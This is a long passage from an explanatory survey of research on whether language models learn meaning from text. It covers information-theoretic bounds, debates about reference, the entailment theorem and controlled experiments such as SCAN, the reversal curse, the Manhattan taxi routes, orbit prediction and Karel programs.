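Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, drop the demand for perfection and calculate how often a guess about meaning can be right. They return to what the speaker intends. In their model, M is the intended meaning, U is the utterance, and C is the context, which covers everything other than the current utterance, including the earlier conversation. They measure uncertainty as entropy, in bits. Two equally likely possibilities amount to one bit, and four amount to two bits. The uncertainty about the meaning that remains after someone has heard the utterance splits into two parts:

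H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

H(M | U, C) is the uncertainty about meaning that remains when a listener knows both the utterance and the context. Cheng and Cotterell assume that it is small, since people usually understand each other. I(M; C | U) is how much the context reduces uncertainty about meaning once the utterance is known.

Suppose that a couple have two daughters and two sons, and that one parent is equally likely to ask about any of them. Before the parent speaks, there are two bits of uncertainty about which child is meant. The question "Has she phoned?" rules out the sons and leaves one bit. The other parent knows that the elder daughter is travelling, and so knows that she is the one meant. If M is the child meant, U the question and C what the other parent knows, H(M | U, C) is 0 and I(M; C | U) is 1 bit.

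The ceiling follows from two facts. A model's internal representation of an utterance is computed from the utterance, so it cannot contain more information about the meaning than the utterance does. And a known result in information theory, Fano's inequality, connects uncertainty to the chance of a wrong guess, e:

H(M | U) ≤ H₂(e) + e × log₂(|M| − 1)

H₂(e) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right, and the last term is the uncertainty about which other meaning is correct when the guess is wrong. |M| is the number of possible meanings. With four children and one bit of uncertainty remaining, the condition becomes 1 ≤ H₂(e) + 1.585e. The smallest e that satisfies it is about 0.19, so no method of guessing can be right more than about 81% of the time.

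But anyone who hears only "Has she phoned?" has to choose between two equally likely daughters and will be right 50% of the time. The 81% ceiling is valid but far too high here, because the formula takes into account only how many bits of uncertainty remain, not how they are distributed. If the utterance had made one child 81% likely and the other three about 6% each, the uncertainty would also have been one bit, and a guesser could have been right 81% of the time.

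Cheng and Cotterell compared the ceiling with actual guesses in several experiments. In artificial languages with 10 meanings, some symbols always had the same meaning, while others could be decoded only with the context, which acted as the key to a cipher. A small network trained on symbols and meanings, without the contexts, stayed below the ceiling in all six languages. A properly calculated ceiling cannot be exceeded, so the experiments with natural language are useful mainly for showing how close the models came to it.

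The first of these used Mandarin, in which speakers often drop a pronoun that the listener can infer. After a shared dinner, someone can ask "have chewing gum?" to mean "do you have chewing gum?" Cheng and Cotterell collected 904,996 short utterances from television subtitles, each with exactly one pronoun, which the speaker had dropped in 20.3% of cases. The task was to identify the pronoun, spoken or dropped, from 12 options. They used six open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, three of which had also been trained on images. For each model, they trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property from the model's internal activations. They compared the results with a baseline that copies the pronoun when the sentence contains one and otherwise guesses "I".

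The baseline was right 85% of the time, and the models did barely better. Cheng and Cotterell give the ceiling as 93% in one place and 94% in another. Most of the accuracy comes from sentences in which the pronoun is present. If the baseline gets all of those right, it recovers only about a quarter of the dropped pronouns, while a model at the 93% ceiling could recover about two thirds.

The cause of this gap is unclear. The calculation appears to treat each utterance as one of 13 forms, the 12 pronouns and the empty slot. A guesser who sees only the form can do little better than the baseline, so the loose bound accounts for much of the gap. But the models read the whole sentence, and its other words can offer clues about who is meant, so their true ceiling may be above 0.94. Their poor results suggest that the sentences contain few such clues or that models of this size make little use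 of them. Cheng and Cotterell lacked the computing resources to test larger models.

The other experiment used a colour game. A speaker and a listener see the same three coloured chips, and the speaker describes one of them, for example as "darkish red", so that the listener can click on it. Cheng and Cotterell kept 38,975 rounds, in all of which the listener had chosen correctly. The probes received only the description and had to predict the colour to within 0.2 on a scale where each of the three dimensions of colour runs from 0 to 1. The estimated ceiling was 0.70, and every model fell below it. "Darkish red" is a good description when the other chips are green and blue, but it covers many shades. The estimate of the ceiling comes from a classifier built on a language model's representations, so it depends partly on how good that classifier is.

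The theorem applies to an utterance in isolation, which is a narrower subject than the paper's title suggests. A chatbot normally receives the earlier conversation, and the reader of a novel has the previous chapters, so much of what the theorem counts as context can reach a model as text. The bound limits what anyone can recover from a message without its setting, with or without grounding. A person who found a note saying "Has she phoned?" would face the same bound, despite a lifetime of seeing and touching things. Nor does the bound prevent a model from learning how settings affect meaning, because a great deal of writing describes a situation and then reports what people said in it.

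### Inference, reference and speech communities

Bender and Koller's argument assumes that meaning must connect words to something outside language. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reject this assumption in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). They hold that a term's meaning lies largely in its conceptual role, the way it relates to other concepts in the same mind. Someone who understands "grandmother" and hears that Rosa is Ann's grandmother can infer, without having met Rosa, that she is a woman and that one of Ann's parents is her child. On this view, text is a promising source of meaning because it is full of such relations. The theory also implies that researchers cannot tell whether a model has learned these relations just by knowing its training task. They have to examine how its internal states relate to one another, as some have done with colour words.

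A word's conceptual role does not fully determine what the word refers to, even for a learner who gets every inference right. Philosophers illustrate this with Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth, a distant planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but consists of a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets drew the same inferences from the word "water", yet the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth.

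Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, think this story supports the view that language models' words can refer. They are externalists, who hold that a word's reference depends largely on facts outside the speaker's head. Their main example is Luke, a student who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, a false claim that he proved arithmetic incomplete, which Kurt Gödel did. When Luke repeats the sentence in a text message, he says something false about Peano. His word refers to Peano because he picked it up from a community whose use of the name goes back to the man. This holds even though Luke's only substantial belief about Peano really describes Gödel, and he has never met either man and could not tell them apart. By contrast, ants whose tracks happened to spell the same sentence would not have said anything about Peano.

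A language model has read the same kind of sentence as Luke, and Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the usual argument against its words referring is mistaken. The model's input is more than bare form, because people have a history of using each word in it to refer to things. That history can determine what the model's words refer to, whether or not the model has access to it. The remaining question is whether the model belongs to the linguistic community in the relevant sense. Mandelkern and Linzen think that a speaker may need at least an implicit intention to use words as the community does, which a child has and an ant lacks. They leave the case of language models open.

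Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues that a word's history does not by itself determine what the word refers to. The history can explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to XYZ, since XYZ played no part in the word's history on Earth. But it cannot explain why the word refers to water and not to oxygen, because every sample of water that people ever pointed at also contained oxygen. Ostertag points out that Saul Kripke, whose account of names Mandelkern and Linzen rely on, required a person who learns a name to intend to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from. If such an intention is necessary, the debate returns to whether a model can intend anything.

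In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that language models' sentences have no literal meaning because the models lack the necessary intentions. They begin with ambiguous sentences. When someone says "A bat is stuck in the window", her intention settles whether the sentence is about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. If she means the animal and the object turns out to be a cricket bat, most people would judge that she said something false, even though everyone else could see what was in the window. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all words, arguing that any string of sounds could belong to many possible languages and only the speaker's intentions decide which conventions apply. They accept that readers can still acquire true beliefs from the models' sentences.

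The examples make a good case that intentions matter for ambiguous sentences, but it is harder to establish that no model has intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye rest that claim partly on the premise that models learn from text and so have no information about the things words refer to, which is close to what the argument from form was meant to prove. Their argument would need a separate defence for systems that also process images or act on files. Even if models do lack intentions, that affects whether their own sentences mean anything, and they could still work out correctly what other people's sentences imply.

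In their rejoinder, *On the referential capacity of language models* (preprint 2024, *Computational Linguistics* 2026), Baggio and Murphy accept that Mandelkern and Linzen's argument holds for a narrow class of words, mainly proper names and terms for natural kinds such as "water". They also see a practical reason to want it to hold, because if "Peano" in a chatbot's biography refers to nobody, readers cannot call the biography's mistakes false. But the history of "democracy" or "love" does not lead back to an object that someone once named. What "here" and "us" refer to depends on where the speaker is and whom the speaker has in mind, and a language model has no location in a room and, in their view, no intentions.

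Baggio and Murphy also reject externalism itself. In their view, words work as instructions to the mind, which builds its own model of the world, and reference is something people do with words. Luke's message and the ants' tracks give a reader the same marks, and the difference lies in what the reader's mind does with them. This position is no more favourable to language models, because Baggio and Murphy hold that the models also lack the mental systems that the instructions are supposed to address.

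They mention a model trained only on photographs of ant trails that happen to spell English sentences, and they think it obvious that its fluency would have no philosophical significance. Suppose the trails spelled out, letter for letter, the text on which another model had trained. If the two models had the same design and starting parameters, they would end up identical and answer every question the same way. Yet according to externalism, the other model's words might refer, while those of the model trained on ant trails could not. No behavioural test could detect this difference, so neither GPT-2's wrong answers about trophies and lost keys nor the right answers of later models are evidence about reference in the externalist sense.

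In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière ask what could make a vector in a neural network be about something in the world. Neural networks calculate with vectors, which are long lists of numbers, whereas older AI programs manipulated symbols. They separate five kinds of grounding that other researchers often treat as one, including sensorimotor grounding, which involves perception and action, and referential grounding, the link between a representation and the thing it represents. They consider referential grounding the essential kind. They draw on theories in which a representation gets its content from its causal history and from what it has been selected to do, and argue that some language models can have referential grounding, particularly those whose post-training rewards answers that people judge to be good. They also argue that adding cameras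 or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

If they are right, post-training does more than improve how a model talks to users, because human judges give the world some influence over which internal states survive. But a person who rewards a correct statement about Athens connects the model to Athens only as far as the reward depends on the facts, and people also reward answers that merely sound right.

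### Entailment in a model's probabilities

William Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen proved a more hopeful theorem in *Entailment semantics can be extracted from an ideal language model* (2022). It shows that, under certain assumptions, a perfect next-token predictor contains enough information to tell whether one sentence entails another, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. GPT-2 made mistakes about this kind of implication in Marcus's essay.

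The idea is that people do not put sentences together at random. After "I have two cats", a speaker is unlikely to say "I don't have a cat", which contradicts it, or "I have a cat", which adds nothing. "One is orange" is a natural continuation. The theorem assumes ideal speakers who follow principles that the philosopher Paul Grice described: they try to be informative and avoid wasting words. A speaker who has said x goes on to say y with a probability proportional to

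exp( i(y | x) − c(y) )

where i(y | x) is the information that y adds after x, and c(y) is the cost of saying y, which is higher for long or complicated sentences.

For a speaker with fixed beliefs, the test can be derived in a few steps. Ending the text adds no information and has some cost, c(stop). The log probability of saying y after x, minus the log probability of stopping there, is therefore i(y | x) − c(y) + c(stop). If the speaker then repeats y, the repetition adds no information, so the same difference is −c(y) + c(stop). The score is the first difference minus the second, which cancels the costs and leaves i(y | x). A score of zero means that y is as redundant after x as it would be after itself, so x entails y. In the example, "I have a cat" scores zero after "I have two cats", and "One is orange" scores above zero.

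The calculation uses only probabilities of text, and a perfect predictor of what such speakers write would supply these exactly, so part of meaning would be recoverable from form. The full theorem averages over many speakers with different beliefs, which creates a flaw that its authors later acknowledged in a correction. A sentence that nearly contradicts the previous one can also score about zero, although such pairs should be rare.

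Because real people are not ideal speakers and real models are not perfect predictors, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried the test on actual models in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*. The models ranged from GPT-2 to the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's open model Llama 2. They used sentence pairs that people had labelled as entailment or not, and measured how well the score separated the two groups on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

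The score separated the pairs better than chance on all four broad collections, though far from perfectly. Models that were better at predicting text also separated them better, and in one family of models with checkpoints from different stages of training, the separation improved during training. But entailed sentences were more likely continuations than other sentences, whereas the theorem predicts that they are unlikely and have low scores. The predicted direction held in some special cases, notably where the entailment depends on "and" or "or".

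To find out why, Merrill and colleagues searched books, encyclopedia articles, news and reviews for sentences that the preceding five sentences already entail. These made up 0.24% to 1.88% of the sentences they checked, depending on the source, whereas ideal speakers would produce fewer than one in 10,000. People repeat themselves for emphasis, as in a restaurant review that complains about a lemon in a beer and then adds that it was not an orange but a lemon. They also sum up, and they state conclusions after giving the reasons. The test still came out reversed when Merrill and colleagues adjusted it for speakers who repeat things in case the listener missed them. They had more success with the idea that an explanation makes the conclusion easier to process, which could make entailed sentences more likely, but this doesn't yet explain why "and" and "or" behave differently.

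The result counts against the 2022 theorem as a description of human writing, but it still supports the broader idea that probabilities of text reflect relations of meaning. How much support it gives depends on why the models rate entailed sentences as likely. The models may have learned that people draw conclusions from what they have just said. Or entailed sentences may tend to repeat words from the sentence before, and models may give repeated words higher probability. Bender and Koller cite a study in which BERT relied on this kind of overlap in one of the same collections, and Merrill and colleagues' baseline, which is based on sentence length, would not detect it. An experimenter who wrote the training text could separate the two explanations by controlling how often entailed sentences occur and which words they share with the sentences before them.

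## Experiments on models whose training data is known

When a model trained on web text gives a wrong answer, it can be unclear whether the model failed to learn or the web text lacked the information it needed. Experimenters can settle this by writing the training data themselves. If the data included every word in a question and enough examples to work out the rule, a mistake cannot be due to missing data. Asking about invented people also rules out contamination, where a model answers correctly because the test material was in its training data.

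Researchers control the training data in two ways. Some train a small network from scratch on data that a computer program generates. Others take a large model already trained on web text and fine-tune it, which means continuing its training briefly on a small set of new documents. These researchers know only the new documents, and the model still has what it learned before.

In these experiments, the meaning of an expression is what it implies, such as the actions a command calls for or the place a set of directions leads to. The experiments do not test whether a model can connect a word to a thing outside its data.

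### Jumping twice

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, the best-known early test of compositionality. A small grammar combines 13 words into 20,910 commands, and the network has to translate each command into its one correct sequence of actions. "Jump left" means turning left and then jumping. "Jump around right" means turning right and then jumping, four times.

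Lake and Baroni tested 180 versions of recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and were then the standard design for machine translation. They split the commands between training and testing in several ways, and the best accuracy varied greatly from one split to another.

| Commands in the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands needing more actions than any in training | 20.8% |
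| Combinations with "turn left", after training on "turn left" alone | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump", after training on "jump" alone | 1.2% |

In the last test, the networks were trained many times on "jump" by itself, and on "walk", "run" and "look" in every combination. Someone who knows what "jump" and "walk twice" mean can follow the instruction "jump twice", but the networks almost never could.

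The result for "turn left" helps to explain why. Left turns occur in the correct answers to many other commands, such as "walk left", so the networks had plenty of evidence about how that action fits into a sequence. The jumping action occurred only in answer to the single word "jump". The network's representation of "run" was close to those of "look" and "walk", but its representation of "jump" was not close to any other. Lake and Baroni concede that a network might lack evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking, so they added some combinations with "jump" to the training data. With 8 of them, accuracy on the remaining combinations was 38.3%, and with 32 it was 88.4%. The network was generalising, but gradually, whereas a learner with the rule "for any x, 'x twice' means doing x two times" would need no extra examples.

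Even the successful results were inconsistent. One network that handled "turn left" well could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not the shorter command "jump right and turn left".

SCAN is weaker evidence about people than about networks, because Lake and Baroni did not test any people. They suspected that people would find the "jump" test easy, but anyone taking it would already have a lifetime's experience with verbs. Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018), in *Jump to better conclusions*, argued that SCAN does not always require the kind of generalisation it was meant to measure. They reversed the task, so that a network had to recover the command from the actions, and found that models that did well on SCAN did not necessarily do well on the reverse. Convolutional networks later scored higher than recurrent networks on SCAN, but according to *Compositionality decomposed*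 (2019) their errors were unsystematic, which suggests that they had not fully mastered any of the rules.

Lake and Baroni had proposed a remedy: training a network on many small tasks with similar rules so that it would learn how to learn them. They tested this in a 2023 *Nature* paper, *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. In each round of training, a transformer received a few examples from a new artificial grammar and had to work out further combinations. The nonsense words changed meaning every round, so memorising their meanings didn't help. The trained network combined unfamiliar words about as systematically as people who took the same test, and made some of the same mistakes. Networks trained this way on SCAN-style tasks also passed the "jump" test, but still failed when the answer had to be longer than any they had practised.

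Lake and Baroni's 2023 result counts against the idea that neural networks cannot combine words by rule. But they designed every round of training to reward combination, whereas web text was not written for that purpose.

### The reversal curse

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports that a language model can learn a fact in one order without being able to use it in the other. For example, a model that has learned that Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* may be unable to answer the question "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?"

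Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 invent names and descriptions, then paired them at random to create fictional people. For 30 of these people, every training document gave the name before the description, and for another 30 the description came first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings so that a model could learn the fact and not just one sentence. For a third group, separate documents gave the same fact in both orders, as a hint that facts can be reversed. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 base models on these 3,600 documents and tested them with new wordings.

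When the training documents put the description before the name, the 175-billion-parameter model gave the right name for 96.7% of prompts containing the description, but the right description for only 0.1% of prompts containing the name. When the documents put the name first, the model gave the right description for 50.0% of prompts containing the name, but never gave the right name when prompted with the description. The 50.0% is lower than the 96.7% partly because a long description is harder to match word for word than a name.

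A model that scores near zero may still have learned something, since training could make the right name more likely without making it the most likely. Berglund and colleagues checked for this by comparing the probability of the right name with that of a random name from the same documents. They found no significant difference in any of 12 training runs, on models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Other training settings, a dataset of 40,000 documents and a different family of models did not improve the results either.

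Their explanation starts from next-token prediction. Suppose a document reads "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*." The name comes before "the director", so training adjusts the parameters to make this description likelier after this name. The model has to predict the name before anything about the film has appeared. It never has to predict the name from the description, so nothing in the training strengthens that link.

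The same models could reverse a fact when it was stated in the prompt. GPT-3 models of four sizes were given a fact in one order and asked for it in the other, and all answered correctly every time except the smallest, which scored 96.67% in one of the two directions. The models could therefore infer "B is A" from "A is B", but training had stored the fact in a way that did not include this inference.

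The reversal curse is therefore good evidence about what a model retains from its training text, but poor evidence that it misunderstands a sentence it is reading. It also bears on Sutskever's claim that good enough prediction would amount to understanding. A text that says "A is B" makes it more likely that some other text says "B is A", so a perfect predictor would have learned from the first to expect the second. GPT-3's failure to do this was a failure of prediction too, and making the model 500 times larger did not reduce it.

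People also find some things, such as the alphabet, harder to recall backwards. But Berglund and colleagues know of no human case in which learning something in one order doesn't help at all with recalling it in the other.

"The Reversal Curse" also tested whether models can reverse facts they learned from the web. GPT-4 could name a parent of a celebrity in 79% of cases, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. For these pairs, it could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For instance, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

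That gap is less conclusive than the one in the experiment with invented people, because Berglund and colleagues did not know what data GPT-4 was trained on, and post-training might have taught it to avoid naming private individuals' relatives. However, they found a similar gap in Llama-1 base models, which had no post-training. Web pages also mention Cruise far more often than his mother, so few texts would lead from her name to his. The curse should appear under these conditions, but they would also make the question hard for most people.

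Later researchers reduced the problem by changing the training. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which learns to fill gaps in text as well as continue it, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. Modified fine-tuning raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed but names and other chosen phrases kept intact. These models did far better on reversal tasks than models trained ordinarily with the same amount of computation. If changing the direction of prediction removes most of the failure, the cause is much narrower than a general inability to learn meaning from text.

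### Learning from the prompt and learning by fine-tuning

Berglund and colleagues had shown that a model can handle a fact differently depending on whether the fact is in its prompt or its parameters. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared the two cases more systematically in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They either fine-tuned the model on a set of documents or put all or a large part of the same set in the prompt.

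The model answered nearly all the reversed questions about the invented celebrities correctly when the documents were in the prompt. After fine-tuning, it answered almost none correctly, because it favoured names that had appeared as answers during training, whatever the question.

They then replaced familiar words with made-up ones. One dataset contained statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the model had to say whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. Another gave pairs of premises, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", from which it follows that all troff are yomp. The model did better on both with the documents in the prompt than after fine-tuning on them, although the difference was smaller for the simple comparisons. The fine-tuned model got some syllogisms right. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that word association is enough for a few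 of these, since a model that has often read "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" may find "All X include Z" likely without following the logic.

Their largest dataset was more like an encyclopedia. They took 110 real categories of animals and objects, with their properties and relations, replaced the words with nonsense and wrote 2,200 short articles. Fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals on this dataset. A model trained on text saying that birds include eagles, and also that eagles have wings, can use the fact about wings to help conclude that eagles are birds. The reversal curse is therefore most severe for isolated facts, like those about Daphne Barrington, and weaker when a fact belongs to a larger body of knowledge.

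Lampinen and colleagues also used in-context learning to improve fine-tuning. They put the training documents in the prompt, had a model write out what followed from them, including reversals, and added these conclusions to the fine-tuning data. This greatly improved the results of fine-tuning, which often became better than those from having the documents in the prompt. The added sentences only stated what the original documents had implied, which shows that much of the information was already in the training text but ordinary fine-tuning had not made it usable.

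One test remained hard for both methods. When the only fact the articles gave about a category was which larger category it belonged to, the model rarely drew the further conclusions, and having the articles in the prompt hardly helped. Lampinen and colleagues tested only one model, which was not a reasoning model, so they cannot say how much writing out intermediate steps would change the comparison.

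### Taxi routes and the map of Manhattan

Facts about femp and glon are simple enough that a researcher can list every correct conclusion. A street map allows a harder test, since a model might learn to give good directions without learning how the streets connect. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes through Manhattan. Each route began with a start and a destination, then gave one compass direction for each stretch of road. The models never saw the map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street.

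The usual test is whether the model's next turn is legal, meaning that there is a street in that direction. Nearly 100% of the models' turns were legal, but Vafa and colleagues use a simple game to show that such a score can prove little. Two players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs deep, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without using any information about the board, makes legal moves more than 99% of the time because a column is rarely full.

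They therefore added tests that depend on the whole map. If two routes bring a taxi to the same corner with the same destination, the same directions are legal from there on. A model that gives the same continuations a probability above a threshold after both routes is treating them as ending in the same place. They also forced detours by replacing some of the model's chosen turns with other legal ones and letting it continue from there.

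The results depended on the kind of route in the training data. One set contained only shortest routes, another contained shortest routes on maps with street lengths slightly altered to imitate traffic, and the third contained random walks. The last column of the table comes from *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026), a later study of the same kinds of model, and the rest comes from Vafa and colleagues.

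| Training routes | Training tokens | Valid routes without detours | Valid routes when 10% of turns are random detours | Intersections identifiable from the model's activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 120 million | 99% | 8% | 12.7% |
| Shortest, altered street lengths | 1.7 billion | 96% | 3% | 17.1% |
| Random | 4.7 billion | 99% | 100% | 99.6% |

The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest path for 97% of new pairs of start and destination. Yet when random detours replaced only 1% of its turns, the share of valid routes fell to 69%. The model trained on random routes still completed 74% of its routes when random detours replaced three quarters of its turns, but it failed the same-corner test about half the time. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a map from the routes it produced, the map contained streets that pointed in impossible directions and flyovers that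 do not exist. They concluded that even this model was very far from recovering the street map.

Beckmann and colleagues reach a different conclusion about the model trained on random routes. They found a distinct pattern in its internal activations for nearly every intersection. To test whether the model used these patterns, they replaced the pattern for the taxi's current intersection with the pattern for another intersection near the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the model then made the move that would reach the destination from the new intersection. It never made that move without the replacement, and made it in 8% of trials when they substituted a random intersection's pattern.

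According to an analysis by Beckmann and colleagues, the model has learned the map well but sometimes loses track of the current intersection. The patterns for thousands of intersections share a small part of the network's capacity and interfere with one another. This matters most late in a ride that is still far from its destination, a situation that almost never occurred in training but is common in the tests. The signal for the current intersection weakens there, the signal for a wrong one can become stronger, and the model makes a turn that would be legal somewhere else. When the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every move, the share of rides that passed the detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%.

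That repair is only partial, but the finding changes how to interpret the strange reconstructed map. A driver could make the same illegal turns because their map is wrong or because they have a good map but are lost. Beckmann and colleagues' measurements still support the original conclusion for the two models trained on shortest routes. Neither had a distinct pattern for most intersections, and neither could handle detours, although both almost always gave legal directions on ordinary trips.

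*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that, on the same task, adding layers improved the results substantially, while making each layer wider hardly helped. Beckmann and colleagues found that a deep, narrow model with far fewer parameters than the one in the table performed better on detours, although its map was no better.

### Orbits without Newton's law

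Johannes Kepler worked out the shape of the planets' orbits, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also applied to much else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that could predict planets' positions, as Kepler could, would also learn something like Newton's law. They simulated 10 million sequences of planets orbiting suns and trained a 109-million-parameter model to predict the next position. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would be exact.

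To find out what the model had learned, they fine-tuned it on small amounts of new data and looked at how it extended them to other cases. A model that represented the orbits in Newton's terms, by masses, distances and velocities, should find a question about force easy, because the force between two bodies follows a short formula:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The model's predictions of force were poor. Vafa and colleagues then used a program to search for the formula that best fit those predictions. From five samples of solar systems, it recovered five different formulas, all wrong. One, F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), does not include the distance. When they gave the true masses, distances and velocities to a simple learner instead, the program recovered Newton's law each time.

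Vafa and colleagues repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies whose masses came from the same range, and the search again produced a wrong formula. The repeat addresses the objection that a planet's mass is hard to infer from its positions, since a light planet and a somewhat heavier one move around a much heavier sun in nearly the same way.

A more serious difficulty is that fine-tuning may not reveal what a model has learned. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, a model often failed after fine-tuning to draw conclusions that it could draw from its prompt. A model might therefore represent something useful about the masses and distances and still generalise badly from a handful of examples about force. The experiment shows that the orbit model does not apply what it learned to questions of force as a physicist would, but it is less conclusive about whether the model represents the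 relevant quantities. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), which revisits the same experiment, describes the reason for the failure as unclear.

Either way, the result weakens the idea that any model that predicts accurately must have learned a deeper explanation. Kepler's ellipses predict the positions almost perfectly, so learning anything further would barely have improved the model's predictions. Vafa and colleagues found something similar in the board game Othello. Models trained on lists of moves often reconstructed a board that was wrong but had the same legal next moves as the real one, so they had learned the part of the board that mattered for predicting the next token.

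The taxi model also qualifies this conclusion. Beckmann and colleagues found that it too represented intersections with the same legal moves in similar ways, but that it learned these groups first and later learned to tell the individual intersections apart. Grouping situations by what can come next may therefore be a stage on the way to a full map, if the training data reward finer distinctions.

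### Programs and the states between input and output

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) describe a case in which next-token prediction led a model to learn something its training text did not state. They used Karel, a teaching language in which a program moves a robot around a grid. Their version had five instructions: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. They generated 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 instructions. Before each program, the training text showed five starting grids and the grids that the program turned them into. The text never showed the robot's position partway through a program.

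They trained a transformer with 350 million parameters from scratch to predict the next token of this text. Given five new pairs of grids, it wrote a program that turned every starting grid into the right result in 92.4% of tests. For the first half of training, the model often wrote the same few programs whatever the grids. It then began to write varied programs. About a quarter of these were correct three quarters of the way through training, and accuracy rose to over 90% in the last quarter.

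Jin and Rinard next trained probes on the model's activations after each instruction to predict the robot's position, its direction and whether an obstacle was in front of it. Combined accuracy was 63.2% for the simplest probe and 82.3% for the most powerful one. Accuracy rose during the second half of training, closely tracking the share of correct programs.

The probe might, however, have learned to work out the robot's position itself, from activations that contained only a list of the instructions so far. To test this, Jin and Rinard kept the programs and activations the same but changed what the instructions meant, so that "turn right" moved the robot forward, for example. They then trained new probes to find the robot's position under the new meanings. If the activations held only a list of instructions, both sets of meanings should be equally easy to learn. The new probes did worse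 than the original ones, at 66.7% against 79.1% for the medium-strength probe and 76.1% against 82.3% for the strongest.

These gaps are good evidence that the model's activations reflect what the instructions actually do. They do not show how much of the 82.3% is due to the model, because a strong probe can do some of the interpreting and the new positions can partly be worked out from the old ones.

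Bender and Koller thought that a model could learn from unit tests only if its developers equipped it to interpret them. Jin and Rinard used a standard transformer that was not equipped in this way, so their result is strong evidence against that condition. It does not refute the octopus argument as a whole, because every program came with five pairs of inputs and outputs, which Bender and Koller would count as partial grounding. It also does not contradict the proof by Merrill and colleagues that no learner can master certain languages with hidden values, because Karel programs have no variables and each instruction always does the same thing.

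### From small models to trillions of tokens

Models trained on the web learn from trillions of tokens, while the taxi models learned from 4.7 billion at most. Smaller experiments can still disprove general claims, because one counterexample is enough. A Karel model that tracks the robot disproves the claim that next-token prediction can never teach a model anything beyond patterns in the text, and an orbit model disproves the claim that a model that predicts accurately has always learned the underlying law. Neither result shows which outcome is more common in models trained on web text.

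The reversal curse has the strongest evidence of carrying over to models trained on web text. Berglund and colleagues found it in models that had already learned from the web, and it was as strong at 175 billion parameters as at 350 million. They also cite Grosse and colleagues, who estimated how much individual training texts affect the answers of models with up to 52 billion parameters. Texts with the same order as the question had far more influence than texts with the opposite order. That study examined ordinary pretraining, so the effect is not limited to fine-tuning.

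More data should hide the reversal curse for well-known facts, because the web usually states them in both orders. Golovneva and colleagues argue that the curse persists even with trillions of tokens because of Zipf's law, the observation that a few words and names are extremely common and most are rare. Any collection, however large, will describe many people only once or twice, always in the same order. A larger model trained on more text would then answer more reversed questions correctly without being any better at reversing facts.

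The taxi experiments suggest that the kind of data can matter as much as the amount. The second model in the table had about 14 times as much training data as the first, and many more parameters, but it did no better with detours. The model trained on random routes did much better. It also had the most data, so the comparison does not fully separate the effects of variety and quantity. But shortest routes rarely show what happens after a wrong turn, and adding more of them would not fix that. Vafa and colleagues also found that an Othello model trained on artificial games, which included many moves that no expert would make, recovered more of the game's structure than one trained on championship games. Web text is varied in subject and style, but people seldom write down what they take for granted, so it may contain too few of the sentences a model needs, just as shortest routes contain too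 few wrong turns.

Small experiments may also make learning look harder than it is on the web. The orbit model had only positions to learn from, whereas the web contains physics textbooks that state Newton's law, work through examples and apply it to new problems. The SCAN networks had no evidence that "jump" was a verb like "walk", but any large collection of English contains many examples of this. Lampinen and colleagues' results with an encyclopedia of nonsense words also suggest that richer data helps, since the model reversed facts better when other facts supported them.

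In other respects the small worlds are easier. Karel has five instructions and a grid of 64 squares. In the taxi models' training data, Manhattan has 4,580 intersections, and a given turn from a given corner always leads to the same place. Beckmann and colleagues caution that a model may need further abilities in more complex settings. There is no complete list of places and rules for the world that web pages describe, so a researcher who finds a gap in a large model's knowledge cannot compare that knowledge with a complete description.

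## Tests of models trained on web text

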